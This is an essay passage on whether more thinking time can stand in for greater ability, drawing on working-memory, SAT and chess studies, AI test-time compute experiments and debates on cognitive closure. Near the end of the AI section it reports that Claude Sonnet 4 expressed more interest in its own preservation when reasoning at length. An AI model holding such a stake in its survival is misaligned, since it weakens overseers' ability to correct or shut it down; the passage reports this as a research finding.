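The abstract of the 1980 paper concludes that, with a suitable system, practice seems to raise memory performance without limit. That is a strong conclusion to draw from one student and one kind of material, but a patient person could certainly repeat Faloon's achievement in other fields. A century of ordinary working hours would give her time for about 870 projects as long as his, if her long-term memory didn't fill up first. Ericsson and Charness (1994), in *Expert Performance*, argue more generally that acquired skills let people circumvent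 the basic limits on working memory. They note that elite performers typically practise at a high daily level for more than a decade, which is a tiny fraction of a million years of reflection.

Chunks have two drawbacks for someone trying to understand a new problem. The first is that she has to unpack a chunk to reason about its parts. Thinking of speed as a single quantity saves her from keeping distance and time separately in mind, but she needs both again if someone asks what happens when the distance doubles and the time halves. The second is that she can only make a useful chunk from parts she already understands. Faloon knew what a good mile time was, but someone who has never grasped how five variables are related can't yet combine them into a chunk.

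### A judgement with 32 cases

An example shows how far notes and steps can go. Suppose a woman has heard that her friend's business partner is stealing from him, and she is deciding whether to tell him. She thinks it depends on five questions:

- Is the story well supported?
- Has she promised to keep it secret?
- Would he want to know?
- Could he do anything about it?
- Would he hear it from someone else anyway?

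Five yes-or-no questions give 2⁵ = 32 possible cases. If she tries to weigh everything in her head, she may well do what Halford warned about and quietly drop a question or two. On paper she can list all 32 cases and decide each one separately. Each case is one concrete situation she can picture as a short story, so she doesn't have to think about how all five answers might vary together. At ten minutes a case, she finishes in five hours and twenty minutes.

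Say she decides to keep quiet in the 16 cases where the story is poorly supported, and in the 8 other cases where she has promised secrecy. Eight cases are left:

| Would he want to know? | Could he do anything about it? | Would he hear it anyway? | Her decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Tell him |
| Yes | Yes | No | Tell him |
| Yes | No | Yes | Tell him |
| No | Yes | Yes | Tell him |
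| Yes | No | No | Keep quiet |
| No | Yes | No | Keep quiet |
| No | No | Yes | Keep quiet |
| No | No | No | Keep quiet |

Once she has the full table, she can look up her decision for any case as reliably as someone with an enormous working memory. She can also use it to notice things about her own judgement that she would probably have missed. For example, sixteen pairs of cases differ only in whether he could do anything about the theft, and her decision changes in only two of them. If she had thought about three or four examples, she would probably have concluded that this question didn't matter. By sorting the rows, she can also find a rule that fits all 32 cases: she tells him if the story is well supported, she has made no promise, and at least two of the other three answers are yes.

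She may still not know why it takes two yeses. Perhaps all three questions bear on whether telling him would help him or only relieve her of a secret, and one yes isn't enough to convince her. If this occurs to her, she can replace the three questions with one and handle cases outside the table, such as one in which he is seriously ill. Otherwise, she has to add illness as a sixth question and work through 64 cases. The table doesn't help her notice a question she has left out. And if she gives too little weight to loyalty every time, she will make the same mistake in all 32 cases.

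Without a unifying idea, the work also grows quickly, because every new question doubles the number of cases. With 20 questions there are about a million cases, which would take her 20 years without a break. With 30 she would need about 20,000 years, and with 40 about 21 million. Someone with a million years to reflect could finish the table for 30 questions but not for 40, whereas the right idea might make the table unnecessary.

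### Reasoning tests with and without a clock

None of this shows whether people with small working memories catch up when they get more time. The most encouraging evidence comes from the psychologist Adam Chuderski, who studied *fluid reasoning*, the ability to spot patterns and relations in problems that need little prior knowledge. The usual test is Raven's Progressive Matrices, in which people complete grids of patterns much like those in the Saarland study.

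Chuderski (2013) gave working-memory and reasoning tests to 1,377 people (aged 15 to 46, according to Scientific American) in *When are fluid intelligence and working memory isomorphic and when are they not?* One group had 20 minutes for the reasoning tests and another had 60, which was practically unlimited. Differences in working memory accounted for all the variance in reasoning in the 20-minute group, after correcting for measurement error, and 38% in the 60-minute group.

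These percentages correspond to correlations of 1.0 and about 0.62. A person one standard deviation below average in working memory would therefore, on average, be a full standard deviation below average in reasoning with the strict limit, but only about 0.62 of a standard deviation below with the generous one. Chuderski thinks people with low capacity used the extra time to learn the kinds of relation in the puzzles, which let them "reduce their distance to high-capacity people." In a second study, a separate test of how well people learned to discover relations helped predict their untimed reasoning.

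So they partly caught up in relative terms. But the comparison is in standard deviations, so the gap in actual points might not have shrunk if extra time also spread people's scores further apart. The two groups also contained different people, so the comparison didn't track whether any individual who started behind caught up. *The broad factor of working memory is virtually isomorphic to fluid intelligence* (Chuderski, 2015) again reports a near-identity between working memory and fluid intelligence on hurried tests, but the unhurried result is the one that matters for patient reflection.

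In a newer experiment that compares the scores directly, Gonthier (2023, *Should Intelligence Tests Be Speeded or Unspeeded?*) randomly assigned 295 French undergraduates to do 18 of Raven's harder puzzles with no time limit, a 20-minute limit, or a 10-minute limit. The last column of the table gives the predicted score gap between someone two standard deviations above average in working memory and someone two below.

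| Time allowed | Average time used | Average score out of 18 | Predicted gap by working memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 11.9 minutes | 10.5 | 4.1 points |
| 20 minutes | 10.1 minutes | 9.2 | 5.0 points |
| 10 minutes | 8.0 minutes | 8.5 | 5.8 points |

Students with no time limit did better than those given 20 minutes (*d* = 0.35) or 10 minutes (*d* = 0.59). The gap between students with better and worse working memories shrank as the time allowed increased, as Chuderski would predict, but chance could easily have produced a change of that size. With about a hundred students in each group, the experiment could also easily have missed a modest narrowing. Gonthier notes that other researchers had also failed to reproduce the stronger link between working memory and scores on hurried tests. Even with no limit, students with very good working memories were about four points ahead.

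The 20-minute limit hurt performance, which is odd because nearly everyone could finish in that time. Students who saw the clock hurried from the first puzzle and on average finished with half their time left. They were also less accurate than unhurried students who spent the same time on a puzzle. Part of the benefit of unlimited time therefore seems to come from not feeling rushed, perhaps because people check their answers more carefully. A person reflecting with no deadline would get that benefit from the first day, and more time wouldn't increase it.

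The unhurried students also used little of the time available to them, stopping after about 12 minutes on average. They spent only 45 seconds on the final puzzle, compared with 73 seconds on each of the two before it, so they seem to have given up. Abler students tended to take longer, especially over hard puzzles, so those who most needed extra time tended to use less of it. Gonthier mentions a few participants in his laboratory who stayed for over an hour trying to solve every puzzle, but nobody knows how the others would have done if they had kept trying that long.

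### Extra time on the SAT

On the SAT, the American university admissions test, extra time widened the gap. In *Effect of Fewer Questions Per Section on SAT I Scores*, Bridgeman, Trapani and Curley (2003) studied students at two national sittings. They couldn't easily give some students more time, so they removed questions from a 30-minute section. Cutting a verbal section from 35 questions to 23 raised the time per question from 51 seconds to 78, and cutting a maths section from 25 questions to 17 raised it from 72 seconds to 106. They then compared scores on the questions that appeared in both the short and long versions.

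Giving students about 50% more time per question raised SAT verbal scores by less than 10 points and maths scores by less than 30, on a scale from 200 to 800. The standard deviation of SAT scores at the time was roughly 110 points, so the gains were less than 0.1 standard deviations in verbal and less than about 0.3 in maths. High scorers tended to gain more than low scorers, and students who scored 400 or below gained nothing.

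Science News' *Extra Time, Math, and the SAT* describes a study by Howard Wainer, Bridgeman and others of about 100,000 people who took the SAT in October 2000. The researchers found that extra time didn't help the less able students catch up. In maths, these students fell further behind, because "the more able, the greater the improvement."

The SAT results may differ from Chuderski's because the tests require different things. A handful of rules is enough to solve all of Raven's puzzles, so a person who starts slowly can learn them during the test. Someone who has never understood algebra can't learn it in an extra 34 seconds, but she might in a year. The SAT results therefore show more about how little short extensions help people who lack the necessary concepts than about what those people could do with long ones.

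### First moves and second thoughts in chess

Chess is a useful test because a computer can judge the quality of a move far better than any human player. In *The role of intuition and deliberative thinking in experts' superior tactical decision-making*, Moxley, Ericsson and colleagues (2012) gave experts and weaker players tactical problems with a clear best move. They used chess software to compare each player's initial preference with their final choice. Both groups improved significantly with deliberation, on both easy and hard problems. A weaker player who thinks for longer is therefore trying to match an expert whose choices also improve with thinking.

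Medvegy and colleagues (2022), in *When do expert decision makers trust their intuition?*, asked 34 chess players for a move after 15 seconds. The players then had 45 seconds to list other candidates and four more minutes to choose a final move. Two grandmasters, with help from a chess program, scored each move from 1 (a blunder) to 5 (the best in the position). Players below master level chose better moves after the extra time and the masters didn't, but the masters' first and final moves both still scored higher. The masters may have had little room to improve on a five-point scale, which would exaggerate how much the weaker players caught up.

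Moxley and colleagues' result has not held up well. In *Intuitive Choices in Chess Option-Generation are Task and Expertise Dependent*, Raab, Klenk and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with 92 players and the same four positions. They deliberately recruited players towards the lower end of the original skill range, who should have had the most to gain from thinking longer. Yet these players' intuitive choices were no worse than their considered ones. The positions may partly explain the conflicting results, because some offered several good moves, and a few more minutes of calculation might not reveal which of them is best.

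In a much older comparison, recounted by Medvegy and colleagues, the psychologist Adriaan de Groot found that a world champion understood certain chess positions better after 5 seconds than a candidate master did after 15 minutes, which is 180 times as long. Gobet and Simon (1996), in *The Roles of Recognition Processes and Look-Ahead Search*, show that the strongest players depend little on long calculation. A top grandmaster played only slightly below his usual level when he faced about half a dozen other grandmasters at once, which left him little time for each move.

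A champion can see so much in five seconds largely because of a stock of familiar patterns learned over years of play. If Ericsson and Charness are right that expert performance comes mostly from practice, much of the difference between the two players in de Groot's comparison comes from time spent before the experiment. The candidate master couldn't make up that difference in 15 minutes, but he might have improved considerably with 15 years of study.

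### From minutes to centuries

Chuderski's generous time limit was three times as long as his strict one. A hundred years is nearly 900,000 times as long as the generous limit, and there is no reliable way to extend a trend that far. If a student who scores 500 in SAT maths gained 30 points every time her time per question increased by half, ten increases would take her to a perfect 800, with a little over an hour per question. A student at 400 gained nothing from the first increase, so by the same reasoning she would stay at 400 however much time she had. Neither prediction is believable, because both students would soon have time to put the test aside and study mathematics.

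The short experiments probably underestimate the benefits of long reflection most by leaving little time to learn. A person working for an hour mostly uses the concepts and chunks she already has, but over ten years she can acquire thousands more. The studies of expertise suggest that these matter more than a few extra minutes of thought. People in experiments also give up, as the French students seem to have done on their last puzzle, whereas we can assume an idealized person to be as persistent as we like.

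Practice may not enlarge working memory itself. Faloon's 230 hours of practice did not improve his span for letters, and nobody has shown that another 230,000 would have. Long practice could give a person so many chunks that she rarely reached the limit on familiar problems, but she would presumably still reach it on problems too new for any of her chunks to fit. If the Saarland researchers are right, memory matters most while a person is working out the rule, which is also when notes help her least.

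The tests also leave out the problems that matter most for comparing her with a greater mind. Whoever wrote each SAT question and matrix puzzle already knew the answer, so the tests contain only problems that some human can solve. The five-way interaction comes closest to a task nobody can do, but a person with a pencil can solve even that once told which figures to add and which to subtract. No experiment has given people a century to work on a problem that nobody yet knows how to solve.

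## How far does longer thinking replace a more capable AI model?

Researchers can compare the effects of longer thinking and greater ability in AI models, though they can't give a person a century to think and then compare her with someone more capable. A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and its training sets its *parameters*, the numbers that determine what it writes. Without changing the parameters, a researcher can let the model write a hundred times as many tokens before it answers, and then put the same question to a more capable model. *Test-time compute* is the computation a model uses to answer a question, as distinct from the computation used to train it. Giving a model more test-time compute is roughly like giving a person more subjective time.

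### Longer reasoning and repeated attempts

A model can use test-time compute for one long chain of reasoning, in which each step builds on the steps before it, or for many separate attempts at the same question. The long chain is more like a person reflecting, while the separate attempts are more like a thousand copies of that person who each think for an hour without talking to one another. Someone still has to decide which of the copies' answers is right.

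*Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) measured how much this last step matters. On a set of maths problems, a small model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, had a *coverage* (the share of problems solved in at least one attempt) of 82.9% after 100 attempts at each problem and 98.44% after 10,000. But when the researchers had to choose one answer per problem without looking at the solutions, by majority vote or by using another model to score the answers, they often missed the correct ones, and the best improvement in accuracy over the same range was from 40.50% to 41.41%.

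A computer program is easier to check, because anyone can run it on test cases. DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct fixed 15.9% of a set of real software faults with one attempt and 56% with 250 attempts. At the time, the best single-attempt result for any system was 43%. A weaker model can therefore outperform a stronger one by making many attempts, if there is a good enough way to check them.

How much persistence it takes depends on how often the model succeeds. If each attempt independently has a chance *p* of being right, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts is right is 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ:

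| Chance that one attempt succeeds | Chance of a success in 100 attempts | Chance of a success in 10,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 63% | almost 100% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1% | 63% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.01% | 1% |
| 0 | 0 | 0 |

Someone who sees only failures can't easily tell the last two rows apart. Brown and colleagues gave eight Pythia models 10,000 attempts at each of a set of competitive programming problems, and none solved any of them. The researchers suspect that Pythia's training included too little code. A billion attempts might have produced a solution, but making that many begins to resemble trying every possible program in order.

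A larger model uses more computation per attempt, so it gets fewer attempts for the same total. Brown and colleagues compared two Llama models on equal computation, counting a problem as solved if at least one attempt succeeded. On three sets of maths problems, the 8-billion-parameter model always solved a larger share than the 70-billion-parameter model. On the programming problems, the larger model almost always did better.

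### Early exchange rates

*Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (Jones, 2021) gave one of the first measurements of this trade-off, using many neural networks trained to play Hex, a game in which two players take turns placing pieces and each tries to connect two opposite sides of the board. The networks choose moves using a tree search, which explores possible continuations, and a larger search takes more test-time compute. On a nine-by-nine board, a network with ten times the training needed only about a fifteenth as much search to play equally well. If the same rate held, a network with a hundredth of the training would need about 225 times as much search.

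In Jones's experiments with the board game Hex, about fifteen times as much search compute made up for a tenfold cut in training compute. That rate is fairly favourable to the idea that time can stand in for ability. But Jones varied the search only from 1 to 512 positions, and each network's rating levelled off as its search grew. Hex also suits search unusually well, because the program can use the rules to determine exactly when a line of play has won.

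Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally*, asked whether extra thinking time can substitute for greater ability in language models. On high-school competition maths, they compared a version of Google's PaLM 2 with a model that had about 14 times as many parameters. The larger model gave a single answer to each question. The smaller one could revise its answers repeatedly, or search through partial solutions while another model scored each step.

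The two models had equal total budgets, counting both training and use. Training a larger model costs more, so the smaller one had computation to spare, and it could spend more per question if it had fewer questions to answer. With *M* times fewer parameters than its rival, it could use

*M* + 3(*M* − 1)/*R*

times its ordinary computation on each question, where *R* is the number of tokens it writes in use divided by the number it read in training. For *M* = 14, that comes to about 258 times as much when *R* is 0.16, but only 16 times as much when *R* is 22.

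The smaller model could often match or beat the larger one on easy and medium questions, especially when *R* was low. Extra computation helped very little on the hardest questions, where the larger model did better. Snell and colleagues conclude that the two kinds of computation "are not 1-to-1 'exchangeable.'"

This result is less surprising than it sounds because of how they defined a hard question. They sorted questions by how often the smaller model got them right in 2,048 attempts, so the hardest questions were by definition those it almost never got right. They chose mathematics because they expected extra computation to help most when a model already has the knowledge it needs. Even under these favourable conditions, the model needed some ability to solve a problem before more time helped much.

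Revision also changed about 38% of the model's correct answers into incorrect ones when the model had no way to choose among its drafts. Taking a vote among the drafts or having the scoring model choose prevented most of this harm. A person who repeatedly reconsiders a sound conclusion might well need a similar safeguard.

*Can 1B LLM Surpass 405B LLM?* (2025) reported a much larger substitution. With a well-chosen strategy, a model with 1 billion parameters beat one with 405 billion on a standard set of 500 maths problems. But the best strategy depended heavily on the choice of *process reward model*, a separate model trained to judge each step of a solution. The small model therefore had outside help in selecting which lines of thought to pursue, as well as extra thinking time.

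### What longer reasoning makes possible in principle

There is also a mathematical argument that longer reasoning gives a model new abilities. Most language models are *transformers*, networks that process text through a fixed number of layers. A transformer that answers immediately can use only those layers, however long the question is. If it writes down intermediate steps, it can read them back and build on them.

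Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, worked out how much difference this makes. Consider a map of one-way streets, and ask whether it is possible to drive from one junction to another. On standard assumptions in complexity theory, no transformer that answers immediately can solve this problem for maps of every size. What a transformer can do with intermediate steps depends on how fast their number grows with the length of the question, *n*:

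- If the number of steps grows only as the logarithm of *n*, the transformer gains very little and still can't solve the street problem.
- If it grows in proportion to *n*, the transformer can imitate any finite-state machine, a device that reads its input one symbol at a time and has a fixed number of internal states.
- If it grows as *n*², the transformer can solve the street problem.
- If it may grow as any fixed power of *n*, transformers can solve exactly the problems in the class P, which are those that a Turing machine can solve in a number of steps bounded by a fixed power of *n*.

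For a 1,000-token question, these rates correspond very roughly to 10, 1,000 and a million steps. With no limit on the number of steps, transformers can simulate any Turing machine, according to an overview of such results in *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026).

In the proofs, the transformer's text plays much the same role as Bostrom's scrap paper. The transformer writes down what the Turing machine does at each step and later looks up what it wrote, so the growing text serves as the tape. Merrill and Sabharwal's construction also idealizes some details of how a transformer reads its own text.

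These results show that *some* transformer can solve each of these problems, but not that a particular trained model can. Someone could choose parameters that carry out the right procedure, whereas a trained model has only the procedures it picked up in training. The patient person who could execute any program had the same difficulty, because she still had to find the right program.

### Does training add new ideas?

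Experiments on reinforcement learning bear on whether a more capable model has ideas that a weaker one lacks. In this kind of training, a model practises on problems with checkable answers and becomes more likely to use reasoning that succeeds. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared models before and after such training. The trained models did much better on the first attempt, but with tens or hundreds of attempts, the "base" models, which hadn't had this training, caught up and then overtook them. On one set of maths problems, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version when each had 128 attempts.

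The base models might just have been guessing, since a maths answer is often a single number. To check, the researchers read a base model's solutions to the 25 hardest problems it had solved in a set of grade-school questions. For 24 of them, at least one solution contained correct reasoning.

Yue and colleagues infer that this training mostly helped the models find reasoning they could already produce, and even narrowed the range of problems they could solve. If so, much of what looks like greater ability is a saving of time, and a base model given enough attempts and an answer key could solve the same problems without the training. When a model learned from a stronger model's solutions, it did acquire new patterns of reasoning. This is some evidence that a more capable mind can supply ideas that a weaker one wouldn't have found in a realistic number of attempts.

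The claim about reinforcement learning may not hold for better training methods. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues the opposite for training that follows a curriculum.

### When longer reasoning makes answers worse

Extra thinking time can also make a model less accurate. In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) gave models trivial questions that contained distractions. For example, they told a model that it had an apple and an orange, added irrelevant statements about probability, and asked how many fruits it had. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 was almost always right when it reasoned briefly, but its accuracy fell to between 85% and 90% when it reasoned at length. Models often considered the simple answer in their written reasoning and then went back to the distractions.

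DeepSeek R1 had a much larger drop, from 70% to 30%, on questions with five distractions. In that test, the model chose how long to reason, and the researchers compared its shorter and longer responses to the same question. The length may not have caused the errors, because a confused model may write more. Logic puzzles give some reason to suspect this, since longer responses were generally less accurate when models chose their own length, but several models improved when the researchers asked them to reason for longer. Opus 4's trouble with the fruit is stronger evidence that longer reasoning causes errors, because it appeared in both kinds of test.

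Gema and colleagues built these tasks to expose failures, and they found no such decline on standard arithmetic tests. But *When More Thinking Hurts* (2026) found diminishing returns, and eventually losses, from longer reasoning. One model with 32 billion parameters kept benefiting for longer than another of the same size, so model size alone doesn't determine when more thinking stops helping.

### Newer models and larger budgets

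Studies from 2026 disagree about whether weaker or stronger models gain more from extra time. The broadest, *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute, 2026), tested models on software, mathematics, medicine, expert knowledge and hacking. It allowed at least 5 million tokens per attempt, ten to a thousand times the usual limits. Larger budgets raised scores substantially in several fields, but newer models usually scored higher than older ones at large budgets because they solved harder tasks and were more reliable. Extra time did not let the older models catch up, much as extra time on the SAT helped high scorers most.

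A study of software repair found the opposite pattern. In *Where Should a Stuck Agent Spend Its Next Tokens?*, Lyu, Huang and colleagues (2026) had six models of varying ability try to fix 194 short programs that a small model had got wrong. In some trials, the models could first write up to 2,048 tokens of analysis. This raised the share of hidden tests passed by 13.1 percentage points for the least capable model, but the benefit shrank as models became more capable, to 0.7 points for the most capable.

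The two results are compatible. A strong model can often see at once what is wrong with a weak model's program, so a page or two of planning adds little. The strong model has much more to gain when the task is hard even for it and it can use millions of tokens instead of two thousand. Lyu and colleagues also switched off the models' usual hidden reasoning, so their figures measure only the benefit of some brief initial thinking, not of thinking for very long.

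A precise description of what the program was supposed to do raised scores by 6 to 14 points for every model, including the strongest, while an irrelevant text of the same length had no effect. Neither longer thinking nor greater ability fully made up for not knowing what the task required. A patient person can face the same limit. Yudkowsky's Fred, for example, could not have worked out which box held the diamond by thinking longer or by being smarter.

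In other studies, the benefit of longer thinking depended on the task. On *GIM* (2026), a test that combines several kinds of thinking, raising the reasoning setting from low to high improved some models by about as much as the difference between two leading models. Gains were largest on spatial and intuitive problems and smallest on problems about constraints. *Office Comprehension Benchmark* (2026) found no clear benefit from deeper reasoning within a family of models on questions about office documents, but a higher-tier model in the same family did slightly but clearly better, by about 1.7 percentage points.

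*When Agents Slow Down* (2026) tested four models of different sizes on a puzzle about packing shapes together. The largest led at every budget up to 50 million tokens. At 500,000 tokens, it was already 525 rating points ahead of the smallest, which means it would win about 95% of comparisons between the two on the usual Elo scale. But this was one puzzle with five trials per model, and different companies ran the models on different equipment.

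### Problems nobody had solved

Almost all of these tests use questions that humans have already answered. In September 2026, the research institute Epoch AI released a test of 68 conjectures connected with the mathematician Paul Erdős, all still unsolved that August. The mathematician Thomas Bloom chose them for their difficulty and interest. Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) explain in *FrontierMath Erdős* that most open problems ask for a proof of a general statement, so they have no answer, such as a number or a graph, that a simple program could check. They therefore require each model to write its proof in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step.

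In the tests reported in Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), each AI model had one attempt at each of 68 conjectures, with limits of $300 and 72 hours. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra settled two. Two other OpenAI models and two from Anthropic settled none and ran out of budget every time.

Epoch AI then made further attempts with Astra, often with larger budgets, which raised the total cost from about $20,000 to over $220,000 and the number of solved problems from two to five. The three new solutions each cost between $363 and $1,384, so the original $300 limit may have stopped Astra from finding them earlier. The other 63 conjectures remained unsolved after 172 attempts.

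Astra might still be able to solve some of the 63. Most of them had between two and five attempts, and a model with a 20% chance of success on each attempt would fail three times in a row about half the time. The other models, which solved none, might also have solved some if Epoch AI had given them the extra money. Some models may also have found a correct argument but failed to translate it into Lean, which can take far more work than the argument itself.

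Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) records that people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 conjectures by 29 October, many of them through a collection of more than 700 proofs that OpenAI released that month. So at least a dozen of the problems that Epoch AI's attempts had failed to solve could be solved by someone else. It is hard to tell whether better models or more spending made these solutions possible, because reports of AI results in mathematics often omit the number of attempts and the computation used, as Adamczewski and Bloom point out.

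A proof checker can pick out one good proof from a thousand bad attempts. Few other kinds of work have this advantage. Even a blind search would find the proof eventually, but the experiments show that a model needs a great deal of mathematical ability to find it on a realistic budget.

### Differences between models and people

A person learns while she thinks, but the models in these experiments mostly learn nothing lasting. A model that works out a useful method can use it while its notes remain available, but its parameters stay the same, and it ordinarily begins the next problem without the method. A patient person could practise the method for a year, until it became a single chunk in her memory. Tests of fixed models may therefore underestimate how much extra time would help her. Snell and colleagues expect developers to eventually train models on the results of the models' own long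 reasoning, which would be closer to what people do.

Models have an advantage over people in one respect, because a model can look back at many thousands of tokens of its own reasoning at once, while a person can keep only a few items in mind. McFadyen and colleagues had their models replace earlier work with a summary only after 130,000 tokens, about the length of a long novel. So a weaker model's failure on a hard problem isn't much like a person's failure to relate five variables at once, even if both stop producing new ideas.

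A larger or newer model has usually learned more facts and methods, and may also be better at abstraction. If it succeeds where a smaller model given more time to think fails, the smaller one may only have lacked a fact or method it could have found in a book, as Brown and colleagues suspect of Pythia. The comparisons therefore don't isolate the abilities that quality-enhanced idealization would improve.

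For questions about values, the lack of a way to check answers is probably the most serious difference. Suppose a model writes 10,000 answers to the question of whether to break a promise to help a stranger. No proof checker or set of test cases can pick out the best one. A majority vote would select the answer the model was already most likely to give. A scoring model would introduce someone else's view of what counts as a good answer, which matters more if models of different capability favour different values.

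Longer reasoning can also change the preferences a model expresses. In some of Gema and colleagues' tests, Claude Sonnet 4 expressed more interest in its own preservation when it reasoned for longer. Extra reasoning clearly did harm on the fruit-counting question, where everyone knows the answer is two, but nobody has a correct answer for judging whether Sonnet 4's longer reflections on its own survival were an improvement.

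## Are some ideas out of reach however long a person thinks?

Some philosophers think the human mind is built in a way that prevents anyone from grasping certain ideas, however long they think. If they are right, a person with unlimited time would go on failing to grasp those ideas. She might have no way to tell that she should stop, just as a language model's long run of failures doesn't show whether it would ever succeed.

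### The case for closure

In *Can We Solve the Mind–Body Problem?* (1989), the philosopher Colin McGinn calls a type of mind *cognitively closed* to a property or theory if minds of that type can't form the concepts needed to grasp it. He regards minds as biological products that, like bodies, vary in what they can do. A monkey can think about things that a rat can't, and people can think about things, such as electrons, that a monkey can't. It would be a remarkable coincidence if human minds were the first able to grasp everything.

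The linguist Noam Chomsky and the philosopher Jerry Fodor reached similar conclusions, which *The end of science?* (Boudry, Vlerick and Edis, 2020) describes and then criticizes. Chomsky thinks people do science with a particular set of mental abilities that suits some questions and not others. He calls the questions within its range *problems* and the ones outside it *mysteries*, and he considers it a truism of biology that humans have such limits. Fodor argues, without relying on evolution, that any finite mind has some built-in structure that restricts what it can represent, so there are bound to be "thoughts that we are unequipped to think."

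These arguments make it likely that people have some limit, but they don't show where it is. It might lie in a part of physics that has no bearing on how anyone should live. In *How Our Biology Constrains Our Science*, Vlerick (2017) complains that nobody has made clear how human biology constrains scientific theories, and that this vagueness often leads people to infer closure without good reason.

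McGinn thinks people can't grasp whatever property of the brain explains conscious experience. He is sure that some natural property does explain it, and he suspects that the explanation is rather simple. But people can look for that property only by examining their own experience, which doesn't reveal how it depends on the brain, or by studying the brain from outside, which doesn't reveal the experience. He adds that a full theory would have to tell people what a bat's experiences are like. He thinks they can't form that concept, just as a man born blind can't form the concept of seeing red.

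McGinn says in a footnote that a large increase in general intelligence wouldn't remove this limit. He expects our descendants to remain unable to solve the problem, however large their frontal lobes become, as long as they form their concepts of the world from perception and introspection. If he is right, a person with more time would get stuck at the same point as a person with a better memory and sharper reasoning. Quality-enhanced idealization would help only if it gave the person a new way of forming concepts.

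### Four ways to miss an idea

An idea can be out of a person's reach in at least four senses, and arguments about closure often slide from one to another:

- She can't discover it. Most people who use calculus could never have invented it.
- She can't understand it when someone tells her. McGinn compares this to five-year-olds trying to understand relativity.
- She can't grasp it intuitively, although she can state it correctly and use it.
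- She can't even frame the question that it answers. A monkey isn't puzzled by electrons, because it has never wondered what matter is made of.

McGinn separates framing a question from answering it. He imagines a mind that can form ideas only by copying what it perceives, so it can never conceive of atoms. It might still notice that a gas presses harder on its container when heated and sense that there must be a reason, but it would remain puzzled forever.

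In *Psychological Closure Does Not Entail Cognitive Closure*, Vlerick and Boudry (2017) argue that McGinn confuses understanding something intuitively with having a correct theory of it. McGinn concludes that people can't find the true theory of consciousness, but Vlerick and Boudry think his evidence shows only that people find the subject bewildering. Physicists find quantum mechanics bewildering too, and it still gives extremely accurate predictions.

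Boudry and his co-authors illustrate the difference with a tesseract, the four-dimensional equivalent of a cube. Probably no one can picture one. But it takes two choices to specify a corner of a square (left or right, top or bottom) and three to specify a corner of a cube, so it takes four for a tesseract, which therefore has 2⁴ = 16 corners. Four edges meet at each corner and each edge has two ends, so there are 16 × 4 ÷ 2 = 32 edges. A patient person could work out a great deal about the shape this way without picturing it.

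Being able to reason correctly about something without picturing it is more reassuring for geometry than for values. Someone who correctly counts the edges of a shape knows how many there are, even if she can't picture them. But if she can state a view about the best kind of life and say correctly what it implies in any situation, yet isn't moved by it, she may have learned what somebody else values without coming to value it herself.

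### Language and other tools

The philosopher Daniel Dennett thinks the comparison with animals fails because people have language. A monkey can't understand a question about electrons, whereas people do understand the questions they supposedly can't answer. They can also combine familiar words into an unlimited number of new sentences. If a book of ordinary sentences could state the solution to the mind–body problem, it is hard to see what would stop people from understanding it one sentence at a time. Boudry and his co-authors also quote Dennett's remark that anyone who frames a supposedly unanswerable question has begun the investigation that might answer it.

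But understanding sentences takes more than grammar. Grammar lets a person combine the concepts she has, and a solution might require a concept she can't build from those. McGinn's blind man can read any sentence about red and learn a great deal about it without knowing what it is like to see it. The mind that keeps wondering about the heated gas does so even though it has framed its question well. Dennett has shown that people differ from monkeys in an important way, but that difference doesn't guarantee that people can reach every answer.

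Boudry and colleagues put more weight on tools. Nobody can see ultraviolet light, but instruments convert it into something visible. Scientists can't model the climate in their heads, so they use mathematics and computers. Metaphors are tools too, and people can build one on another. Newton explained orbits by imagining a cannonball fired from a mountaintop. Once people found the solar system easy to picture, Ernest Rutherford could use it as a picture of the atom. Students of quantum mechanics start by trusting the mathematics, but after years of practice many can sense that an answer is wrong before they calculate it.

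Because people can combine such tools without any obvious end, Boudry and colleagues think anyone who declares a subject out of reach should have to show that no possible combination would help. They expect any real limit to be more like a swamp than a wall. Progress would become slower and harder, but it would never have to stop. The slowdown could be enough to stop a researcher with a forty-year career in practice, while someone with a million years could keep making progress.

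Vlerick and Boudry acknowledge that failing to prove the mind is closed doesn't prove it is open. Also, many of the most useful tools for thinking are other people. Probably no single physicist understands every detail of the discovery of the Higgs boson, although the scientific community does. That arrangement works in physics, but it works much less well for a person deciding what she herself values, since she can hardly leave part of the understanding to a colleague.

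### Are people universal explainers?

The physicist David Deutsch rejects closure altogether. In Dwarkesh Patel's interview *David Deutsch*, he argues that the brain is a universal computer, so its hardware limits it only in speed and memory, and people can add more of both. He also addresses the astronomer Martin Rees's suggestion that aliens might have concepts humans could never comprehend because alien brains have the right specialized hardware. Deutsch replies that a specialized part of a brain only works out which signals to send to the other parts, and an artificial device could do the same. He thinks someone who lacked the part of the brain needed for love could feel love with a substitute.

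Even if this reply is right, she couldn't have reached the concept just by thinking longer if she needs the device to have it. That is compatible with Deutsch's view, because he allows people to alter their brains, but Rees could still be right about a person who has only notes and a library.

Patel presses Deutsch on differences between people. In one survey, 21–24% of Americans had such poor literacy that they couldn't find the expiry date on a driving licence. Patel asks whether they could explain quantum computing. Deutsch says yes, except for people with brain defects. He attributes the rest of the difference to "software", which includes what people have learned and what they care enough to learn. His example is Brett Hall, who says he would like to speak Mandarin but will never want it enough to do the work.

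Patel points out that identical twins raised in different families have very similar IQ scores, with a correlation of about 0.8. He thinks hardware explains this better than software does. Deutsch suggests that some unknown feature of the twins might lead different parents to treat them alike. That is possible, but he doesn't identify the feature. If Deutsch is right that the difference is in software, extra time should help enormously, because a person could learn whatever she had missed. If Patel is right, time might still help, but there is less reason to expect it to remove the difference.

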